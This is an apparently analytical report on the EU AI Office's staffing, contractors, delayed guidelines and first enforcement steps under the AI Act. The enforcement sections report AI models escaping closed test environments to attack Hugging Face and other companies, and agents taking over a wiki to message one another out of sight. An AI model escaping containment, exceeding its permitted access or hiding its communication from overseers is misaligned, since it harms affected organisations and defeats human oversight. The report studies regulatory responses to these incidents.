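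The plan contains a more relevant project, an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which the Commission wants to support from 2027. The Commission admits that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, and calls it "a matter of urgency" to have some of this expertise in Europe. The new body must cover cybersecurity and may cover other risks, such as biology. But it is meant to help providers comply with the Act as well as support the office's regulatory work. If the body tests a model for a provider and the office later investigates that model, the office will need someone else to check it.

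### The contractors

The office's largest known purchase of outside expertise is a 2025 tender. In the notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the European Commission asked for help assessing the risks of GPAI models. The EU AI Act Newsletter put the tender's total value at €9.08 million. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post encouraging safety researchers to bid, gives values for the first four of the six lots that add up to €6.8 million, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two.

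| Lot | Subject | Value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2 million | – |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €2.28 million, together with lot 6 | Technopolis Group and partners |
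| 6 | Software for testing AI agents | See lot 5 | – |

Contractors for the five risk lots all have the same tasks. They hold workshops with the office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes too high. They then build tests that only the Commission can see, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. They also add suitable public tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risks and brief the office regularly on new models and incidents. On request, they can run more complex studies, such as an uplift study, which measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

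The American non-profit FAR.AI leads the work on CBRN risks and, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), will work with the AI Office for three years. Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. SecureBio had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026), so the EU is partly buying experience that the US government helped to fund.

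The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO, Leiden University and the University of Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028 and includes designing risk models, tests and a technical toolkit for checking compliance.

If all six contracts last three years, the office spends only about €3 million a year on them, roughly the cost of 24 contract agents. The CBRN lot comes to €600,000 a year for six organisations, an average of €100,000 each, which is less than one contract agent costs. The office can therefore buy only a little of these rare specialists' time. An uplift study with many participants could use up a good part of the yearly budget.

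### The Mythos test

The office's reliance on others became visible in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first, only selected organisations, most of them American, could use it. The UK's AI Security Institute could also test it, as heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported, but no EU body could.

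The Commission could ask for access to Mythos but could not yet demand it. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, and Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing because of the short notice. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began in August.

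At the end of May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, the company's programme for letting important organisations test Mythos before a wider release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported the offer on 1 June. ENISA could not start yet. A source told Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" on the European side and on how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model.

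ENISA got access in September, to a version called Mythos 5. By then it was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's release on 3 September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the wait for Mythos from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* puts it at five months, counting from the April announcement.

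Anthropic restricted Mythos to a few users worldwide because it considered the model dangerous, whereas OpenAI had already released Astra, so the five-month gap doesn't measure how much more cooperative OpenAI is. ENISA may also have been able to reuse security arrangements it had just worked out for Mythos. The negotiations show that, besides a provider's consent or a legal power, a regulator needs a secure place to run the model and people who know what conditions to accept. The EU was still working on the conditions in June.

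ENISA can't enforce the AI Act, and Anthropic offered access two months before the Commission could have compelled access. It is therefore doubtful that ENISA's access is, as The Next Web describes it, one of the first clear examples of the system that the Act was designed to create. It is also not public which configuration ENISA is testing or whether it may share all its results with the AI Office. To use the results against Anthropic, the office would probably have to repeat the tests under its own powers and choose the model version and safeguards itself.

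The EU could also lose voluntary access again. In its action plan, the Commission promised guidance by the end of 2026 on how providers should give European organisations access to models with strong cyber abilities. It wants the guidance to include a plan for cases where a provider or a foreign government cuts off access, as happened to the British institute in September. The guidance won't create new obligations for providers.

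### What the office can't outsource

Outside experts often have several roles. The Commission bars panel members from being employed by a provider or having a contract with one during their term, and it publishes their declarations of interest, according to Agence Europe's 2025 report *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. This addresses the most obvious conflict, but other connections remain. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, sits on the panel that advises the office on evaluation methods, while FAR.AI develops such methods for the office under contract. Technopolis helped the office prepare the Code of Practice and is now designing tools to check compliance. SaferAI, whose policy lead Chloé Touzet commented on the office's staff shortage, is paid under one of the office's contracts.

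None of this is improper, and a rule against all such links would leave the office with hardly anyone to consult. But someone has to notice when an adviser recommends a method that their own organisation sells. Providers will also look for such links. The procedural rules require the Commission to consider any evaluations an expert has already done for the Commission, and any ownership, management or staff the expert shares with a provider, so the contractors who know the office's work best may face the most objections.

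Confidentiality further limits whom the Commission can appoint. An evaluator may see a model's source code or weights, which are worth billions to the company and could be dangerous if misused. Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to assess whether the expert's information security is adequate. A large research institute can usually meet this condition. A professor with only a laptop or a non-profit with ten employees may have to work on the Commission's premises, if the Commission has suitable rooms and computers.

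The hardest task to outsource is judging the contractors' work. Suppose a contractor reports that a model solved 30% of the tasks in a private biology test. An official without technical knowledge can't tell whether that makes the model dangerous. A specialist would ask whether the tasks resemble the difficult steps in making a weapon, how experts score on them, and whether the model had enough time and computing power. The specialist might conclude that the test was too easy, or that the model would have solved 60% with a better set-up.

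Two specialists for each of the six lots would be 12 people, about a third of the AI Safety unit and fewer than the office would need to do all the testing in-house. One specialist could check a contractor's report while the other worked on a case, and the office would still have one if the other resigned. It probably has more than two for cybersecurity already. For CBRN risks and manipulation, hiring even two would make it much less dependent on its contractors.

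## Did a shortage of staff cause the missed deadlines?

A shortage of staff probably delayed the Scientific Panel and several sets of guidelines, which were the AI Office's own responsibility. It contributed less to the delay of the Code of Practice, and very little to the lack of technical standards and national authorities, which other organisations were responsible for. The EU postponed the high-risk rules mainly because those standards and authorities were missing, but also because of strong pressure from business.

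### What was late, and by how much

The AI Act set a date for four of the eight main items in the table, and the Commission missed all four. The other four had no legal deadline, but companies needed them before the rules applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the due date for the panel, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists most of the other dates.

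| Item | Legal due date | Published or set up | Delay | Timing relative to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | None | 4 February 2025 | – | 2 days after |
| GPAI Code of Practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 69 days | 23 days before |
| Guidelines for GPAI providers | None | 18 July 2025 | – | 15 days before |
| Training-content template | None | 24 July 2025 | – | 9 days before |
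| Guidance on serious incidents with high-risk systems | 2 August 2025 | Draft only, 26 September 2025 | 55 days for the draft | Rules postponed |
| Scientific Panel | 2 August 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 303 days | 62 days before enforcement |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft only, 19 May 2026 | 106 days for the draft | Rules postponed |
| Guidelines on transparency | None | 20 July 2026 | – | 13 days before |

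At the end of July 2026, the European Commission still labelled both the transparency guidelines and the high-risk guidelines as drafts, but they were at different stages. The Commission had approved the content of the transparency guidelines on 20 July, according to the cover page of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). By November, its web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) listed them as adopted and offered them in 22 languages besides English. The high-risk guidelines were still a draft in substance and had been open for comment until 23 July. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December, ten months after it was due.

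Some of these delays did little harm. The guidelines on prohibited practices came two days after the prohibitions took effect, but nobody could be fined for breaking the prohibitions until August 2025. The delays to the Code, the provider guidelines and the template caused more trouble together than they would have separately, because a company planning to release a model in August 2025 received all three in the last 23 days before its duties began.

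### Small teams and late consultations

In December 2024, when about 30 people worked on the AI Act, Voss argued that a shortage of staff was to blame for delays. Voss wrote that only a small team was working on the Code, that companies and rightsholders had waited months for the template, and that the Commission had begun consulting on the prohibitions only three months before they applied.

Subsequent consultations also started late. The Commission first asked for views on high-risk classification on 6 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was ten months after the Act entered into force and eight months before the guidelines were due. The Commission published draft guidelines on the transparency rules for comment in May 2026, less than three months before the rules applied, according to its notice, which PubAffairs Bruxelles reprinted as *Commission opens consultation on draft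 guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

This pattern would appear if a small team could start on one text only when another was nearly finished, or if a well-staffed office left work until the deadline approached, so on its own it is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

The history of the high-risk guidelines is better evidence. The first consultation lasted six weeks and closed on 18 July 2025, and the draft appeared ten months later. The office held a workshop in December to collect comments from particular sectors, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* (2026). For most of those ten months, however, nobody outside the Commission was delaying the text. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson attributed the delay to the wish to take in as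 much feedback as possible. A larger team can sort comments and rewrite examples faster.

The office also had many other texts to write. In November 2025, the European Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus listed 12 sets of guidelines in preparation, on subjects from serious incidents to the overlap with data protection law. The Commission also promised to prioritise guidelines on the exemptions for research, which were not among the 12. If each of the 12 sets took two people, they would occupy 24 people, a third of the AI Act staff of July 2026, who were also preparing to enforce the rules on models.

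The office apparently dealt with this by doing the most urgent work first. In November 2025 it published a form for reporting incidents with the most advanced models, but its guidance on serious incidents with high-risk systems was still unfinished in July 2026. That order was sensible because the duties for the most advanced models already applied.

The Scientific Panel is the clearest case, because the Commission controlled every step and there was no visible political dispute about the panel. The Commission accepted applications until mid-September 2025, six weeks after the panel should have existed, and then took eight and a half months to appoint the members. More staff could have shared much of the work of choosing 60 experts, which means comparing applications, checking conflicts of interest and balancing fields and nationalities. But the Commission took about as long to hire its first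 technology specialists, so its procedures may have contributed as much to the delay as the size of the team.

### The Code of Practice

The office organised the work on the Code and shared the writing with independent experts, many of them academics, whom it appointed to chair the working groups. The chairs revised the text after each round of comments from about a thousand participants. The Act allowed only nine months after its entry into force to finish the Code. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the third in March 2025.

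The participants wanted incompatible things. Developers objected to duties they thought went beyond the Act, such as having outsiders evaluate their models. Rightsholders found the copyright chapter too weak, and civil society groups feared that the chairs were making concessions on safety. The American government also criticised the draft in the spring of 2025. When the May deadline passed, the Commission explained that participants had asked for more time to comment.

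More officials could have summarised the comments faster and given the chairs more help, but they could not have settled how strict the Code should be. Because the Code is voluntary, it is useful only if large developers sign it, so the Commission had a reason to spend a few more weeks winning them over. The negotiations therefore probably caused most of the 69-day delay. The small team that Voss pointed to may still explain why the whole process was so rushed, with each draft following the last within weeks or a few months.

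### The training-content template

Every GPAI provider has to publish a summary of the content used to train its model. The Act requires it to be "sufficiently detailed" and leaves the form to the AI Office, so the office had to decide how much companies must reveal. In the template, the Commission asks providers for

- the kinds of data they used, such as text, images or video, and the amount of each within broad ranges;
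- the names of large public datasets;
- whether they licensed data from rightsholders, and whether they used data from their own customers;
- the AI models that generated any synthetic training data;
- the names of the programs that collected data from the web, the period of collection, and the domain names that supplied the most content;
- the steps they took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

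The domain names caused much of the trouble. Authors, publishers and record companies want to know whether a developer used their works, because otherwise they can hardly demand payment or sue. A full list of web addresses or works would serve them best. Developers regard a model's data mix as a trade secret, and a detailed list would also give evidence to anyone suing them. The legislators had not resolved this conflict. In a recital, they asked for a summary that would help copyright holders enforce their rights but also protect trade secrets, and that would be comprehensive rather than technically detailed.

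As a compromise, the Commission requires providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies have to list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

If a large developer scraped two million domains, it would have to name 200,000 of them. A regional newspaper among the other 1.8 million couldn't tell from the summary whether the developer used its articles. A photographer whose pictures appeared on one of the listed sites would learn that the developer scraped the site, but not whether it kept the pictures. Still, the developer would have to reveal more about its sources than most developers had revealed voluntarily. On 30 July 2025, a coalition of rightsholders' organisations said it was dissatisfied with the template, the Code and the provider guidelines.

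The Commission asked for views on the template in the summer of 2024, in the same consultation as the Code, and by December Voss was complaining about the wait. The Commission published the template on 24 July 2025, which gave providers nine days, six of them working days, before the duty began on 2 August. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later.

Most companies had more time than these dates suggest. They have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market, and the Commission could not fine anyone over a new model's summary until August 2026. But a developer that had not recorded where its data came from could not reconstruct that information in nine days. If the Commission had published the template in 2024, the developer would have known what to record while it was still collecting the data.

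The form probably took ten months from the end of the consultation because the Commission had to choose between two groups with a lot of money at stake, while the same small staff also worked on the Code and the provider guidelines. Writing a form of a few pages doesn't take a large team, but more people might have saved a few months, mainly by working on all three texts at once.

### Technical standards

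Harmonised standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical steps. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, each provider of a high-risk system has to work out for itself, for example, what level of accuracy is adequate, and be ready to defend its answer.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards, not the Commission. In May 2023 the Commission asked them to do so by April 2025. Marcelin's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament, reports that they missed that deadline and then missed the Commission's extension to August 2025. It also reports that the first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026 and that the rest were still in development.

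Experts from companies, research institutes and national standards bodies write the standards, and they have to reach broad agreement. The Commission requested the standards seven months before legislators agreed on the Act, so the experts started work on requirements that could still change. A larger AI Office would not have removed either difficulty.

However, the office could have prepared a substitute. When standards are late, the Act allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", technical rules of its own that have a similar legal effect. The European Union lists the delay of both the standards and the specifications among its reasons for the postponement. With enough engineers, the Commission might have had specifications ready for at least some of the requirements. This is the best argument that staffing mattered here, but the Commission would have needed much the same experts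 who were already busy with the standards, and industry would probably have resisted rules written without its involvement.

According to Marcelin, the Commission had not requested standards for GPAI models by October 2026. It refers providers to the Code of Practice, although only a harmonised standard gives them the presumption of compliance. The Commission may have preferred to wait until methods for testing models are better established, or it may have lacked the staff to prepare a request. It has not given staffing as a reason.

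### National authorities

Every member state had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test high-risk systems. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of these preparations, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

Member states were slow to catch up. Each country also has to give the Commission a single point of contact, and Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, counted eight of 27 on the Commission's list in March 2026. In late July, when national authorities were about to begin enforcing the transparency rules, the Future of Privacy Forum still named only eight. Five of these (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) had notified theirs, while the entries for Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain awaited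 a final national decision.

The list may understate how ready the countries are, because a government can choose an authority, new or existing, before it notifies the Commission. But companies with questions, and officials in other countries who want to pass on a case, still need to know whom to contact.

Staffing in Brussels explains almost none of the member states' delay, because the AI Office can advise governments but can't pass their laws or fund their regulators. The Commission could take slow member states to court, but a case would need lawyers and could easily outlast the delay. The delay may instead add to the office's work, since companies without a national authority to ask are likely to turn to the Commission.

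### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

In the Omnibus proposal of 19 November 2025, the Commission said the high-risk rules should be postponed because member states were late in designating authorities and testing bodies, and companies lacked standards, guidance and tools for complying. It warned that applying the rules anyway would significantly raise costs and slow innovation. The legislators gave much the same reasons in the final law. Neither the proposal nor the law mentions a shortage of staff at the AI Office, though the office was partly responsible for preparing the missing guidance.

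The need for standards was real and predated 2025. In an earlier edition of its timeline, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) cited the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which considered it crucial to have the standards before the high-risk rules applied. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, thought the extension reasonable.

But there was also political pressure. The Commission had promised in February 2025 to reduce the burden of EU rules on business, and in October national leaders asked it to simplify the rules further, including digital law. More than 110 European companies lobbied for a two-year pause, according to Duball. Niestadt (2026), in a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that business representatives asked for a new timetable, while NGOs and citizens disputed the need for one. The Commission estimated that later dates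 would save between €68 million and €204 million.

The final law delays the rules for uses such as recruitment by 16 months and those for AI in regulated products by 12, less than the two years the companies wanted. The Commission had proposed to start the rules six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other support was available, with the dates now in the law as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan for those more easily, but the rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply in December 2027 even if most of the standards are still missing.

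Duball writes that the Commission's lag played a key role in the Omnibus's fast passage. That is plausible, but the lag doesn't plausibly explain the proposal itself, which came 75 days before the high-risk guidelines were due. The Omnibus also contributed to the lag. On 26 January 2026, a week before the deadline, Renate Nikolay, a deputy head of DG CNECT, told a parliamentary committee that the Omnibus would give the Commission more time to prepare its guidance and the standards.

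Once the Commission had proposed a delay, it had less reason to hurry. It also had a good reason to wait, because legislators were changing the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether a system is high-risk. They reached agreement on 7 May, according to Osborne Clarke. The Commission published the draft guidelines 12 days later, which suggests that it was waiting for the agreement. If so, a larger team might have finished a draft by February, but the Commission might not have published it.

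If the guidelines had been published on time, companies would still have lacked standards, and many countries would still have had no notified authority. More staff at the AI Office would therefore probably not have prevented the postponement, unless the Commission had used them to write common specifications well before 2025.

### Which delays more staff would have shortened

If a shortage of staff were the main cause, the delays should have become shorter as the office grew. The number of people working on the AI Act more than doubled between December 2024 and July 2026, yet the draft high-risk guidelines of 2026 missed their deadline by more than the Code of 2025 did. This suggests that a larger team alone would not have kept the office on schedule, though the test is rough because the workload also grew and the two texts differ.

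The judgements in the table are estimates based on the dates and explanations above. Nobody outside the Commission knows how many people worked on each item.

| Item | Main cause of delay | Would more staff have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel | Late call for experts and slow selection | Yes, probably by months |
| Guidance on serious incidents | Other work came first | Yes |
| Guidelines on prohibited practices, for GPAI providers and on transparency | Late start | Yes, by weeks or months |
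| Guidelines on high-risk classification | Slow drafting, then the Omnibus | Partly |
| Training-content template | Dispute over detail, and a small team | Partly |
| Code of Practice | Disputes among participants | A little |
| Technical standards | Slow work at the standards bodies | Little, except through common specifications |
| National authorities | Slow governments | No |

The office will soon face a similar rush. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must issue guidelines on AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027, legal acts to reduce overlaps with product-safety law by 2 August, and guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September. From 2 August, the office can also enforce the rules on older GPAI models. It hopes to fill its 38 new posts during the same year, so anyone who joins after the spring will arrive too late to do much of the drafting.

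## What has the office done with its enforcement powers so far?

By early December 2026 the AI Office had used only one of its formal powers over model providers, the request for information. It wrote to more than 30 companies in August and later sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Formal proceedings against both may open in December or January. The office has not announced any compulsory model evaluation, corrective measure or fine. Staffing explains only part of this, because lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer is still testing.

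### Three channels for reports

When enforcement began on 2 August, the European Commission opened three channels for reports about AI providers. Anyone, including a company, can use the Complaint Tool to report the provider of an AI system that the office supervises. The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with a provider of systems or models. Downstream providers, which build products on someone else's model, can complain about the model's provider through the third channel. The office promises to treat all reports confidentially.

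Some people with good reasons to complain don't fit any of these groups. For example, a novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her books is complaining about a model rather than a system, and she neither works with the developer nor builds on the model. She can still write to the Commission, but there is no dedicated channel for her complaint. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports it has received, so outsiders can't tell how much work the channels create.

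### The first requests for information

The office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

The requests became public two days later, when Henna Virkkunen confirmed them in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The same day, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission did not name any companies at first. In October, Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic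 and said that several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

The questions covered copyright and security. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training content or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

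Only some developers of the most advanced models received the security questions, because the office had already been in close contact with others. It wanted to know

- how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, including how they protect their buildings and computers;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

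On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Each request must set a deadline, but the Commission has not announced how long the companies had. It has confirmed replies from OpenAI and Anthropic but has not said how many of the others answered.

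The letters' title, "Simple request for information", probably has a legal meaning. Under the DSA and EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but can fine it for not answering only after demanding the information in a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can then impose a fine. This suits a small office, since a letter takes less legal work than a decision and most companies will probably answer it. However, a company can gain some weeks by waiting for the second request.

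### What the office knew about the incidents

The incidents the office is now dealing with became public shortly before its enforcement powers began. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that it had contained an attack by an AI agent but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

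Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their cases before the public knew, and would send more details. The official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally". Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident was "silence". The Commission had said little in public, but it was talking to both companies.

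The next case involved OpenAI's agents, which took over a disused German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, leaving about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Three days later, AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quoted Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as confirming that the Commission had received an incident report and was "looking into it".

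Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent the report. The date matters because providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that OpenAI's leadership had known of the wiki takeover for weeks before the company confirmed it. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nobody has shown that the takeover caused measurable harm, so it is unclear whether either deadline applied.

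In another case, OpenAI filed no formal report of a security incident that the press calls "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) and said that the office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Not reporting the incident isn't necessarily an infringement, because the Act does not clearly define how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

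The office therefore learned of these incidents from the companies, or after outsiders had discovered them. More staff in Brussels would hardly have changed that, because the evidence was mostly in the developers' records. Clearer reporting rules might have helped more, and so might a channel for outside researchers like those who found the wiki. None of the three existing channels obviously fits such researchers.

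### From questions to proceedings

The office first asked both companies informally for documents about the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the companies handed some over, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Euronews article, published on 14 October, was the first to describe the matter as an investigation of the two companies.

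*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission reportedly asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the questions about the incidents to October, so the two reports may describe the same letters. If both companies were among those that got the security questions in August, each has received at least two sets of questions.

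On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Its sources expected the proceedings to open in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, Stanciuc reported on 6 December. The word "investigation" in the autumn's headlines is accurate only in the everyday sense that officials were looking into the matter.

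| Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Informal compliance dialogue | In use since 2025 |
| Request for information | In use since 24 August 2026 |
| Opening of formal proceedings | In preparation, according to Bloomberg's sources |
| Compulsory evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Corrective or interim measures | None announced |
| Preliminary findings | None announced |
| Fine | None |

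Opening proceedings would commit the office to the long procedure that can end in a fine, but it would not mean that the Commission has found an infringement.

### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened, so the exemption may protect them.

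Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably does in OpenAI's case. Küsters points out that the duties to report incidents and keep a model secure apply to providers of models on the market, whereas this model was unreleased and the test was internal. On this reading, the Act offers no clear channel for reporting what may be the most serious AI security incident so far. Küsters considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Aviation avoids the problem by having independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

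The most concrete of several opposing arguments comes from the Digital SME Alliance, which notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI clearly had duties for that model, but it has said that an internal model it never released was chiefly responsible. The Commission might therefore have to work out what each model did, which would require technical staff and detailed records from OpenAI.

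The exception for real-world testing may also help the Commission. The developers had planned closed tests, but their models attacked real companies. MLex (2026) quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, who says the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. A company could answer that it never decided to test anything in the real world, and the exception does fit deliberate testing on the public better than a failure of safeguards.

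The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident individually. If a court accepted that interpretation, a developer could not avoid its duties by keeping its most capable model in-house. But the interpretation stretches the ordinary meaning of "market", especially for a model used only in tests.

The Commission could also base a case on risk assessment. In July, Virkkunen said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that providers must evaluate advanced models and assess safeguards before placing them on the EU market. Some of that work has to happen during development. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is weaker for a model that stays in the laboratory than for one that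 later goes on sale, because the provider must then show that it dealt with the risks.

Legal opinion is divided even about the most prominent incident, the attack on Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) disagrees with Küsters and argues that OpenAI had to report the attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. Whether Anthropic had to report largely depends on which Claude models took part and whether they were on the EU market at the time.

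Timing may also make it difficult to impose fines. The takeover of the wiki and the incidents disclosed in July all happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. The duties for new models already applied, but a provider would probably argue that the Commission can't use the new power to punish earlier conduct. The Commission could avoid this argument by concentrating on failings that continued after 2 August, which may be why it asked what the companies have changed since the incidents.

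Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. He told MLex that a case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption turns out to be broad.

None of this depends on how many people the AI Office employs. A few good lawyers could write the explanation that Lagodinsky wants. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, even an office of 500 could not fine anyone for a failed test, and only legislators could close the gap. The uncertainty still gives a small office a reason to prepare carefully, because losing its first case on this point would weaken its position with every other developer.

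### Draft rules for cases about AI systems

While it was questioning the two developers, the Commission published a ten-page draft regulation on 12 October, setting out procedures for cases about the AI systems that the office supervises directly. According to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026), the draft covers who may see the evidence, how the Commission protects business secrets, and how long it has to impose and collect fines. The public could comment until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The rules will not apply to the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries as long as those concern models, for which the Commission adopted separate rules in July.

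The Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years in total. If the period began in March 2027 and the Commission took one of these steps in February 2029, it would have until February 2034 to impose a fine. Further steps could extend the deadline to March 2037 at the latest.

Long limitation periods help an understaffed office because it can set a case aside for a while without losing it. But contract agents can stay for at most six years, so a case that took the full ten years would outlast any of them who had worked on it from the start. The office would then depend on good records, and witnesses and engineers at the company might have left too.

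Access to the file creates work much earlier, because the office would have to prepare the file for a company's outside advisers. As in cases about models, only they would be able to see it. The file in a case about an AI feature in a large platform could contain confidential material from competitors, business customers and researchers.

The office has been writing rules while handling cases. It has had to enforce the prohibitions and transparency rules for these systems since 2 August, but the procedure for fining their providers was still a draft four months later. Legislators are partly to blame, because they added the systems to the office's responsibilities only in July.

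### The critics and the Commission's reply

In a letter sent before August, researchers and civil society groups asked the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. That period ends by early February 2027. She wanted the request on record before the first decisions so that it would not look like criticism after the fact.

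A second letter, written by The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety centre CeSIA, went to the European Council of national leaders in November. Those who joined them included two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

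The demand for verification is the part of the letter most relevant to staffing, because a lawyer can see that a company has left a question unanswered, but only an evaluator with access to the model can tell that a test result is implausibly good.

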